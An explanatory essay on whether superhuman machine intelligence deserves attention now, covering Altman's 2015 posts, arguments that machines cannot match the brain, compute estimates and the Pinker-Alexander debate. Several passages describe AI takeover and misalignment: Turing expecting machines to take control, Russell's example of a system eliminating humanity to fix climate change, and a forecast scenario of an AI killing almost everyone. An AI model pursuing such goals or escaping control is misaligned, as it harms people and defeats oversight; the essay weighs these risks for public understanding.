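# Does the possibility of superhuman machine intelligence deserve attention now? The case and the main objections

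## The claim that superhuman machine intelligence gets too little attention

Superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), which most writers now call superintelligence, would be a machine that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Mathematicians and philosophers have discussed the prospect since about 1950, and several of them expected it to put people in danger. In two blog posts in early 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up funder Y Combinator, argued that people should spend time or money on this danger before such a machine exists. That December, he, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, as a nonprofit (Fortune, 2024).

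### Altman's two posts

Altman opened *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which Timelines Wiki dates to 25 February 2015, by calling the development of superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone, and people already feared it. He thought a machine indifferent to people was more probable than a malicious one, and dangerous enough. He declined to forecast when SMI would arrive because he found it hard to hold strong opinions about whether it was ten years away or a hundred. He ended by criticizing the "sloppy, dangerous thinking" of people who agree that SMI would be very dangerous but believe that it will never come or is definitely very far off.

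Altman published the sequel, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, the following week. Its main proposal was that governments should regulate the development of SMI, and Dataconomy based a headline on it, *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). Before making the proposal, Altman acknowledged that people had lately discussed the dangers of machine intelligence a great deal. His complaint was now that they weren't discussing remedies enough.

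The concession was fair. VentureBeat noted that his remarks followed comments on AI by Musk and Bill Gates, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the subject's move into the mainstream to 2014 and 2015, with statements by Musk and Stephen Hawking, an open letter and a conference in Puerto Rico. Much less work was being done on remedies. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a charity evaluator's survey of the field, lists two small institutes with budgets of about $1 million a year each, a couple of newer organisations, and a gift of $10 million from Musk for research grants. Galef's *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (2015) reports that in June 2015 Altman told an interviewer that in President Obama's place he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to research on AI safety. The remark, made on a conference stage, was not a budget proposal,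 but it shows how large he thought the gap was.

He gave three reasons why people were not discussing remedies. He wrote that many people are almost proud of how strongly they believe that silicon will never replicate the algorithms in their neurons, so they see no threat. Working out what to do is also very hard, and seems less possible the more one thinks about it. Finally, SMI is probably still decades away, while other problems are pressing now.

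Altman did not reject all these views equally. He thought the people proud of their neurons were simply wrong. He agreed with those who found the problem hard, so much so that he doubted the safeguards he went on to propose would stop anything except accidental errors. The estimate of "decades" was his own. A week earlier he had condemned the belief that superhuman machine intelligence was "definitely very far off", but "probably decades" is less certain and leaves room for an earlier arrival. He objected to using that distance as a reason to delay, because he thought a lot of work had to come first.

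His appeal to pride fits badly with his concession that the public talks about the dangers of SMI but neglects what to do about them. Someone who believes SMI is impossible has no reason to discuss either, so disbelief cannot explain this pattern. The difficulty of the problem explains it much better.

### Terms

Neither post defines SMI exactly, and other writers have set different thresholds. The philosopher David Chalmers made the most careful distinctions in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He reserved the word "superintelligence" for AI++. SMI, meaning a machine better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, is close to his AI+. A person can therefore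 believe in SMI and doubt that AI++ will ever exist.

Human-level machine intelligence, a lower bar than superhuman intelligence, means a machine that does nearly all intellectual work about as well as people do. Some forecasters define it by the average worker and others by the expert, so a predicted date means little without its definition. Both terms concern performance, so a machine could meet either definition without being conscious.

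An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future, in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave TIME the example of a machine that pursues the reasonable-seeming goal of fixing climate change by eliminating the human race. Most misalignment is far milder, and it could cause an existential catastrophe only in a system capable enough to pursue its goals against resistance. Besides misalignment, Altman's list of dangers included people who use machine intelligence to do harm on purpose.

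"Attention" can mean research, policy work or public discussion, and each can grow or shrink without the others. In early 2015 public discussion was already under way, but there was little research, and policy work, by Altman's account, had barely begun. Some criticisms therefore don't apply to all three. For example, the objection that headlines about extinction frighten people to no purpose is not a reason to cancel a research grant.

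### Earlier statements of the concern

Sixty-five years before Altman wrote about proud believers in neurons, the British mathematician Alan Turing described a similar attitude. His paper on whether machines can think (Turing, 1950) lists the objections he expected, including one he called "heads in the sand", which holds that thinking machines would have such dreadful consequences that we should hope and believe they are impossible. He wrote that few people say this so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the question. He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectual people, because they value the power of thinking more highly than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the argument too insubstantial to need refuting and suggested offering consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

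A year later, Turing (1951) treated the dreadful consequences as a serious possibility. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he pointed out that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

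The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, described how machines could come to far surpass human intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

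Discussions of artificial intelligence rarely leave out Good's argument, as Gizmodo noted, but they do not always include the proviso. Chalmers, for example, ended his quotation just before it. Without the proviso, the passage reads as a promise rather than a warning. Good himself held both attitudes. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, so the same reasoning that leads some people to urge caution led him to urge speed. He also found it curious that so few people outside science fiction made his point about the last invention, a complaint of neglect that came half a century before Altman's. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong, which is a reason to distrust confident dates but does not undermine his reasoning about what such a machine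 could do.

Academics mostly ignored the possibility of superhuman machine intelligence. Chalmers observed in 2010 that discussion had taken place largely in internet forums, popular books and independent workshops. He guessed that its highly speculative flavour had put universities off, which is a fourth explanation for the neglect. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to change this with *Superintelligence* (2014), which Altman called the best thing he had seen on the topic. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, judged it markedly clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. Bostrom thought catastrophe was a likely default outcome if nobody solved the problem of control, but he also drew the modest conclusion that the topic was "worth a closer look".

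According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible, or a distraction from the benefits and moral dilemmas of existing technology, which could barely guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". Altman responded to such dismissals in his blog post *Technology predictions*, which lists the opinion that SMI is "prima facie ridiculous" among famously wrong forecasts, beside Lord Kelvin's reported view that X-rays were a hoax.

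By the end of 2015, each camp had an explanation for why the other believed what it did. One was accused of vanity and the other of being swayed by a horror story. Even if these explanations were accurate, they wouldn't settle whether superhuman machine intelligence deserves attention, because people can hold a true belief for a bad reason. Turing had seen this, and after his joke about the transmigration of souls he answered the remaining objections on their merits.

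### The case in five premises

Chalmers recommended that anyone with a speculative thesis write it out as premises and a conclusion, so that opponents can see what they have to deny and what the denial costs them. Altman never did so, but his two posts contain the material for an argument of this form:

1. Possibility: people can build SMI.
2. Timing: SMI may arrive soon enough that preparation cannot safely wait.
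3. Danger: its arrival may bring an existential catastrophe, through misalignment or misuse.
4. Usefulness: work that people can do now would improve the odds.
5. Shortfall: such work gets less effort than the danger warrants.

Conclusion: SMI deserves more attention now than it gets.

The premises on timing and danger use the word "may" without giving a probability. Harm requires that SMI is possible, that it arrives in the relevant period, and that it then goes badly, so the probabilities of these steps multiply. If a reader gives even odds to SMI being possible, to its arriving in that period if it is possible, and to catastrophe if it arrives, the chance of catastrophe is one in eight. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still expect no catastrophe, which leaves the separate question of how small a chance would justify the effort.

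A critic needs to refute only one premise, and critics often disagree about which one is false. Some deny that superhuman machine intelligence is possible because they think no machine can do what neurons do. Others deny it while accepting that machines could reach human level, because they think intelligence cannot go much beyond the human range or that one thing cannot be more intelligent than another across the board.

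The complaint that SMI is decades off while other problems are pressing contains two objections. The first, about distance, bears on the timing premise, but only when combined with a view about lead time, meaning how long preparation takes to become useful. If SMI were forty years away and preparation took ten, people could safely wait thirty years, provided they knew both numbers. The second, about other problems, bears on the shortfall premise, because it concerns how much effort this danger warrants compared with others competing for the same money and people.

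None of Altman's three explanations addresses the premise that SMI would be dangerous. He assumed that most skeptics thought SMI would be very dangerous if it came, but doubted that it would come. That left out critics who expect very capable machines but think people will keep them under control, as they have other powerful technologies. Their objection is at least as important as the one about neurons, and a better theory of the brain would not resolve it.

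People who say that nobody knows what to do deny the usefulness premise. If they are right, effort spent today is at most wasted, and SMI is no safer. Others accept the first four premises but deny the shortfall, because they think the subject already gets enough attention or too much. They include people who argue that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harms that AI does today. This distraction argument applies most directly to public discussion and legislators' time. The suspicion that AI companies gain from the warnings is not direct evidence against any premise, but it is a good reason to discount what their executives say and to look for evidence elsewhere.

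The conclusion is weaker than much of what its defenders believe. Accepting it does not require believing that SMI or catastrophe is likely, or that SMI is a greater threat than pandemics or nuclear war. Chalmers thought that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion was enough reason to think about what forms it might take and whether anyone could influence the outcome. Research might also show that the danger is slight, and that finding would make the work worthwhile. The conclusion also does not imply that anyone should stop building AI. In 2015, Altman instead wanted rules that would slow innovation as little as possible.

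This modest argument is only for more attention and doesn't establish how much, though much of the real disagreement is about amounts. The two institutes with $1 million a year and the imagined $100 billion were both forms of attention, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Altman has since made stronger claims. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", so for him the third of his earlier explanations no longer applies. In December 2026, he told a podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He also said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that go on to do the same, would need limits on its speed and extent. To justify such limits, one has to show not only that the five premises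 hold but also that governments could enforce the limits and that the added safety would be worth the delayed benefits.

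## Whether machines can do what neurons do

The case for attention fails at its first premise if nobody can build a superhuman machine. Altman attributed the belief that silicon will never match neurons partly to pride. That belief can mean several things, and some of the best-known arguments for it support a version that has no bearing on whether machines could be dangerous.

### Process, performance and understanding

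The claim that machines cannot do what neurons do may mean that a machine cannot reproduce the chemical and electrical events by which neurons affect one another. It may instead mean that a machine will never prove theorems, plan campaigns or design drugs as well as people do. A third version is that even a machine that performed perfectly would not understand or feel anything.

Only the claim that machines can't match human performance would weaken the case for attention. SMI is by definition a machine that outperforms people, and any harm it did would come from its actions. A lethal virus designed by a machine could kill people whether or not the machine understood biology in some deeper sense. The brain's processes matter here only if a machine must copy them to match what the brain can do. Whether machines have experiences matters a great deal to how people should treat them, but a machine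 could be dangerous without having any.

Turing took his example of the argument from experience from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that by this standard nobody can know that another person thinks, except by being that person, and that people get by on a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He preferred his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He admitted that consciousness is mysterious, but thought people could find out whether a machine could play the game without first solving that mystery.

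The philosopher John Searle gave the most famous argument of this kind in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, none of which he can read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back answers that read like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argued that a computer running the same program does nothing more than he does, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Many critics reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even though the man alone does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, and so contain the whole system, and still not understand Chinese.

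Assessing the danger of SMI doesn't require settling that dispute, because Searle granted in his thought experiment that the program answers as well as a native speaker, and denied only that it understands. Other critics use "understanding" to mean an ability, and make a testable prediction about performance, that a machine without this ability will fail on unfamiliar problems.

### Copying the brain

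The claim about processes has a sound basis, which Turing discussed as the argument from continuity in the nervous system. A digital computer moves between separate states, but a nerve impulse can vary continuously in size, and a small error in measuring the impulse entering a neuron may make a large difference to the predicted size of the impulse leaving it. A digital machine therefore cannot mimic a nervous system exactly.

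Turing accepted that a digital computer differs from a continuous system like the brain, but thought that an interrogator could not exploit the difference. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine of his time that used continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what such a machine would print as the value of π. But it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Building a machine that reasons well likewise doesn't require predicting what one brain will do at one moment. Neurons are also noisy, and synapses often fail to pass a signal on, so a person's competence can hardly depend on the exact size of each impulse.

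Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, gave a positive argument in his 1980 reply to Searle. Suppose that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips, and that each chip gives the same output as the lost cell for every input. The remaining neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person keeps talking and solving problems as before, even when no neurons are left. Anyone who denies this has to explain when performance begins to fail, and why, if all the signals are the same. The argument assumes that a chip can do what a single neuron does, which is part of what the skeptic doubts. But the doubt is then about single cells rather than whole minds, and it is much harder to see what the obstacle would be there.

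A more general argument comes from physics. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) set it out fairly in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, although they reject its conclusion. The brain is a finite physical system that changes according to physical laws. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer can simulate any such system. A computer could therefore, in principle, simulate a brain.

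Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. First, Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. Second, they say a simulation needs a starting point, and nobody could specify the quantum state of the brain's roughly 10^26 interacting particles, let alone that of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Third, even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain and could not forecast an open environment.

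The last answer concedes too much. A machine that reproduced one history of one able brain would perform as well as a person, and people cannot forecast an open environment either. The point about measurement is right, but it counts only against building a machine by copying a brain particle by particle. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists who do not think that the mind contains anything beyond physics. They disagree with believers in SMI about whether anyone could ever obtain the right program.

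Engineers may not need to copy the brain to match its abilities. Aeroplanes fly without feathers or flapping wings, a comparison that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use in their standard AI textbook. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes the same point by distinguishing simulation from emulation. One system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs by any method, and emulates it if it also goes through the same steps. He thinks most AI researchers need only simulation. They also don't need to match a particular person, because a machine only has to fall within the range of human ability.

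Aeroplanes fly without copying birds. Similarly, even if machines cannot copy the brain, it does not follow that they cannot match it. But the analogy does not establish that another route to intelligence exists, and the remaining arguments for impossibility are meant to prove that none does.

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that mathematical logic had refuted the idea of a mechanical mind. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argued in these steps:

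1. A machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. Someone could write them down as the axioms and rules of a formal system, whose theorems would be the statements of arithmetic that the machine can produce as true.
2. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic has a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system".
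3. If the system could prove that formula, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove it, so the formula is true.
4. The machine cannot produce the formula as true, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is.
5. No machine can therefore do everything that a mind can do.

Adding the missing formula to the machine's axioms does not help, because the enlarged machine has an unprovable formula of its own. So does a machine with a routine for adding such formulas indefinitely.

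The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that the system's formula is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional too. To go further than the machine, a person has to know that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If a person's reasoning is such a system, the person cannot prove its consistency either, and has no advantage over the machine.

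The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* traces this objection to Hilary Putnam and Hartley Rogers. Lucas knew of it and replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people drop when they notice them. He argued that a truly inconsistent system could prove anything, while people do not believe just anything. He later suggested that people may have to assume their own consistency to think at all. But that would not make them consistent, and a person could hold an unnoticed contradiction for life without drawing absurd conclusions from it.

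Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty in 1967. A person has to understand a system thoroughly to write down its Gödel formula, and the program that a human mind runs might be far too complicated for that. If so, people might be machines that cannot find their own formula. C. H. Whiteley had already put Lucas in the machine's position with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula," which everyone else can see is true.

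The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and later gave it a new form. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of the new version. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know I am sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, so F did not capture all my reasoning. This version still depends on a person knowing that they are sound, and Lucas's critics deny that anyone knows this. Penrose concluded that consciousness arises from quantum processes that may need new physics to explain. Even if he was right, engineers might learn to build machines that use the same physics.

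Even if the argument were sound, the case for attention would stand. Turing, answering an earlier form of it, noted that a person who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine, and that others might be cleverer. Lucas replied that he was asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are superior. He called the questions that defeat machines niggling, even trivial, and expected machines to surpass people "in nearly all respects", which would qualify them as SMI.

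*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) gives a more careful version of these arguments. The paper calls a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it always matches or exceeds human ability. It proves that no system can be all three, because people can easily and provably solve some problems that an accurate and trusted system cannot. The theorem does not limit the performance of a machine that is sometimes wrong, as people are. Turing had already told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that a machine could not be both infallible and intelligent.

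### Skills that nobody can write down

Turing described another argument that he thought people relied on without stating it plainly. According to this argument, machines follow rules, but no list of rules can cover every situation a person might face, so people cannot be machines. For example, a driver who knows to stop at red and go at green has no rule for a light that shows both. Turing agreed that no complete list of such rules exists, but he distinguished "rules of conduct", which a person can consciously follow, from "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature that govern a person's body. People may obey complete laws of behaviour without having a complete set of rules of conduct.

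The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed this idea into a long critique of AI, especially in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that much human ability is tacit skill. A chess master sees a good move without working through rules, and people grasp what matters in a situation because they have bodies and grew up among other people. AI researchers at the time were mostly trying to write down the facts and rules behind intelligent behaviour, and Dreyfus predicted that they would get stuck.

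Dreyfus was largely right about that research programme. But his argument applies only to skills that programmers must write down as rules, and a neural network learns from examples and practice without anyone stating the rules. He recognised this difference and, in later work with his brother Stuart, found neural networks more promising, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared much of the human body and way of life. That doubt concerns how closely a machine's abilities would resemble a person's, and a machine with unfamiliar strengths and odd gaps could still outperform people at most intellectual work.

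Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform" has the same limitation. Turing thought her view reasonable given the evidence she had. He suspected that people form their idea of machines by induction. They have seen thousands of machines, each with one narrow purpose and little variety of behaviour, and they conclude that all machines must be like that. He thought many of these limits came from how little the machines could store.

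### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines cannot match human performance. They reason that computers run mathematical models, and that nobody can adequately model a complex system such as a person living among other people, because such a system evolves, depends on its context and has no fixed set of possible states. In their view, no amount of computing power can make up for the lack of an adequate model.

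Their argument depends mainly on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. In a counterexample they take from the physicist Ole Peters, each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply one player's wealth by 0.9, so over time a single player typically loses about 5% a round, and the average over players doesn't predict what will happen to any one of them.

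Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem for machine learning. A learning system fits a model to past data, and the theory guarantees good results on new data only if the same unchanging process generates both sets of data. They argue that people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that depend on history, so past behaviour is never an adequate sample of future behaviour.

However, a program could still succeed without a guarantee. People also learn from one past and then act in a changed world, with no guarantee of success. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as responding adequately to such changes without preparation, and they accept that the brain can do this. By their own account, then, at least one physical system copes without a perfect mathematical model of its surroundings. They would reply that a computer, unlike a brain, can only run a model that a programmer or a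 training process has found. The dispute therefore depends on how well a trained program can cope with novelty.

Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith's earlier book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, establishes much less than they claim. In his view, it shows at most that artificial general intelligence is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques. To prove it impossible altogether, they would have to rule out every technique not yet invented. He also finds their standard too high. They expect self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers have accidents, and a car that had fewer serious ones would be an improvement.

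People can test how machines handle novelty, but Landgrebe and Smith spend half their paper explaining why they distrust the results. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. Memorised answers inflate a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers it.

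Landgrebe and Smith rightly say that bad benchmarks do not prove their thesis. They also predict that machines will fail on tests made from material absent from their training. In 2026, AI systems proved long-open mathematical conjectures, which is strong evidence against this prediction because the systems could not have memorised proofs that did not yet exist.

### A proof that human behaviour is unlearnable

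van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, take a different approach. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so that a program for it exists, and argue that nobody could find the program by machine learning in any feasible time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method that anyone will ever invent. She can collect as many samples as she likes, each pairing a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program of limited size that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ is the set of human ones in situation *s*, her program must choose a behaviour from *B*ₛ with a probability of at least

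|*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *n* measures the complexity of the situations and ε(*n*) is a small margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but not too fast.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples from a source and is guaranteed that either a small program predicts the source perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could solve large cases in practice. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could feed it the puzzle's samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the source would be predictable, and otherwise it would not. Her method would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so no such method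 can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that merely look human-like.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on samples of human behaviour, but the puzzle allows any samples that a fast program could generate. A method that fails on some of those samples might still work on human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured (a record of people's chess moves, for instance, reflects the rules of chess), and learning methods succeed by exploiting structure. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

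Guerzhoy shows that the proof would also rule out tasks that machines can already learn. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for photographs", so the proof would rule out the image recognition that neural networks achieved in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and then show that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim that it is easy to learn. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original proof, published his reply in 2026.

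Guerzhoy (2026) has since added an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. He points out that physical processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings is intractable, either people are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident, or the standard conjectures behind the intractability proofs are false. This is good evidence against strict intractability but gives little indication of the resources required, since evolution had billions of years and a whole planet.

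Even a sound version of the theorem would be about imitation, because Dr. Ingenia needs a program that does what people would do. SMI only has to get better results than people. A chess program can beat every human player with moves that no human would choose.

### The arithmetic of brain computation

None of these arguments rules out a machine that performs as well as a brain, so it makes sense to ask how much computing such a machine would need. Altman suggested a rough method in a footnote to *Machine intelligence, part 2*. He assumed that a brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the junctions across which neurons signal to each other, and that the average neuron fires five times a second. Each firing sends a signal across all of the neuron's outgoing synapses, so the brain's activity comes to

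10^14 synapses × 5 firings a second = 5 × 10^14 synaptic events a second.

The nearest equivalent to a synaptic event in an artificial neural network is multiplying a signal by the strength of a connection and adding the result to a total, which takes two operations. At that rate, the brain's activity corresponds to 10^15 operations a second. If imitating a synaptic event properly took a hundred operations, the figure would be 5 × 10^16.

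The most thorough investigation of this kind is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. He also scaled up from parts that artificial systems can already approximate, such as the visual cortex, and calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that computing physically requires. He found a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, and put the probability that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. He warned that these were back-of-the-envelope figures and that neuroscientists have no consensus on them.

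Altman's simple estimate is well within that range. For comparison, Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that data centres began installing in large numbers in 2025, performs about 2 × 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second.

| Estimate | Operations a second | B200 chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range | 10^13 | 1/200 |
| Altman's sum, at one operation per event | 5 × 10^14 | 1/4 |
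| Probably enough, according to Carlsmith | 10^15 | 1/2 |
| Top of Carlsmith's plausible range | 10^17 | 50 |
| Probability below 10% that more is necessary | 10^21 | 500,000 |

Memory is a tighter constraint than arithmetic speed. A B200 has about 180 gigabytes of fast memory. Storing the strength of 100 trillion synapses at one byte each takes 100 terabytes, or more than 550 such chips, although a quarter of one chip could do the arithmetic. Reading one byte for each synaptic event would mean reading 500 terabytes a second. A B200 can read about 8, so this alone would occupy more than 60 chips. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich whose synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes to store. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

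Large AI data centres have far more than 550 chips, so a machine of this size is feasible. Skeptics sometimes point out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, while 550 such chips draw about half a megawatt. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $55 an hour, before cooling. The machine would be wasteful, but many employers pay more than that for an hour of expert work.

The calculation assumes that a neuron merely adds up its inputs. Real neurons have branching dendrites that process signals before they reach the cell body. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and found that the networks needed five to eight layers. When they removed one type of receptor from the model, a single hidden layer was enough. The result suggests that one operation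 per synaptic event may be far too few for a faithful copy of the brain. It does not show how much of that detail a brain needs to reason, or that an artificial network is the most computationally efficient way to reproduce it. A year earlier, Carlsmith had considered arguments for both higher and lower numbers and found those for lower numbers stronger.

Altman's sum also leaves out the computation a brain needs to learn what it knows. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that used about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A person's first 30 years last about a billion seconds, so on Altman's figures a brain gets through about 5 × 10^23 synaptic events while growing up. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations, some 40 times that number, to train GPT-4, which it released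 in 2023. GPT-4 still fell short of an educated adult in many ways. Either its training method was much less efficient than a child's, or evolution had already shaped the child's brain so that it had much less to learn.

The largest omission from these hardware estimates is the algorithm. Fast hardware is useless without the right software, and Carlsmith stressed that his figures do not imply that AI systems as capable as the brain will arrive soon. In his footnote, Altman treats algorithms as a separate thing to forecast. In 2015 he thought that neural networks had done better than expected at tasks such as captioning photographs, but that unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, was a weak point and probably a critical one. The large language models that followed get most of their knowledge this way, by predicting the next piece of ordinary text.

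## Whether machine intelligence can go far beyond ours

To count as SMI, a machine has to outperform the best people, not just match the brain. Some critics accept that machines can do much of what people do, but think nothing could be "smarter than humans", because intelligence is not a single thing that a machine could have more of. Others find the idea coherent but expect diminishing returns to stop machines before they get far past us. In the autumn of 2026, two well-known writers argued in public about whether superhuman intelligence makes sense as an idea.

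### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, had been sceptical of stories about AI wiping out humanity since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate out of frustration with some of Pinker's social media posts.

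Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", though he stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. Alexander (2026) answered Pinker's arguments one by one on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), on 23 November. They also argued about the motives an AI might have and whether anyone can sensibly put a number on the risk. In a satirical review of the exchange, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) noticed that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. In her view, they disagreed only about what kind of thing the machine is.

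Pinker first objected to treating intelligence as an amount of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull people, clever people, AI and then an omniscient superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others. He added that such a system is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only by observation and experiment.

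Alexander replied that he didn't need a theory of intelligence. In the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. He argued that if this continues, AI will at some point exceed human intelligence. He accepted that progress will level off eventually but saw no compelling reason to expect it to level off just below the human level.

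Alexander also defended the idea of a general ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. He cited studies that found a similar pattern in rats, primates and birds, and across animal species. He said the pattern holds for AI too, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast political events most accurately, often without special training in those skills.

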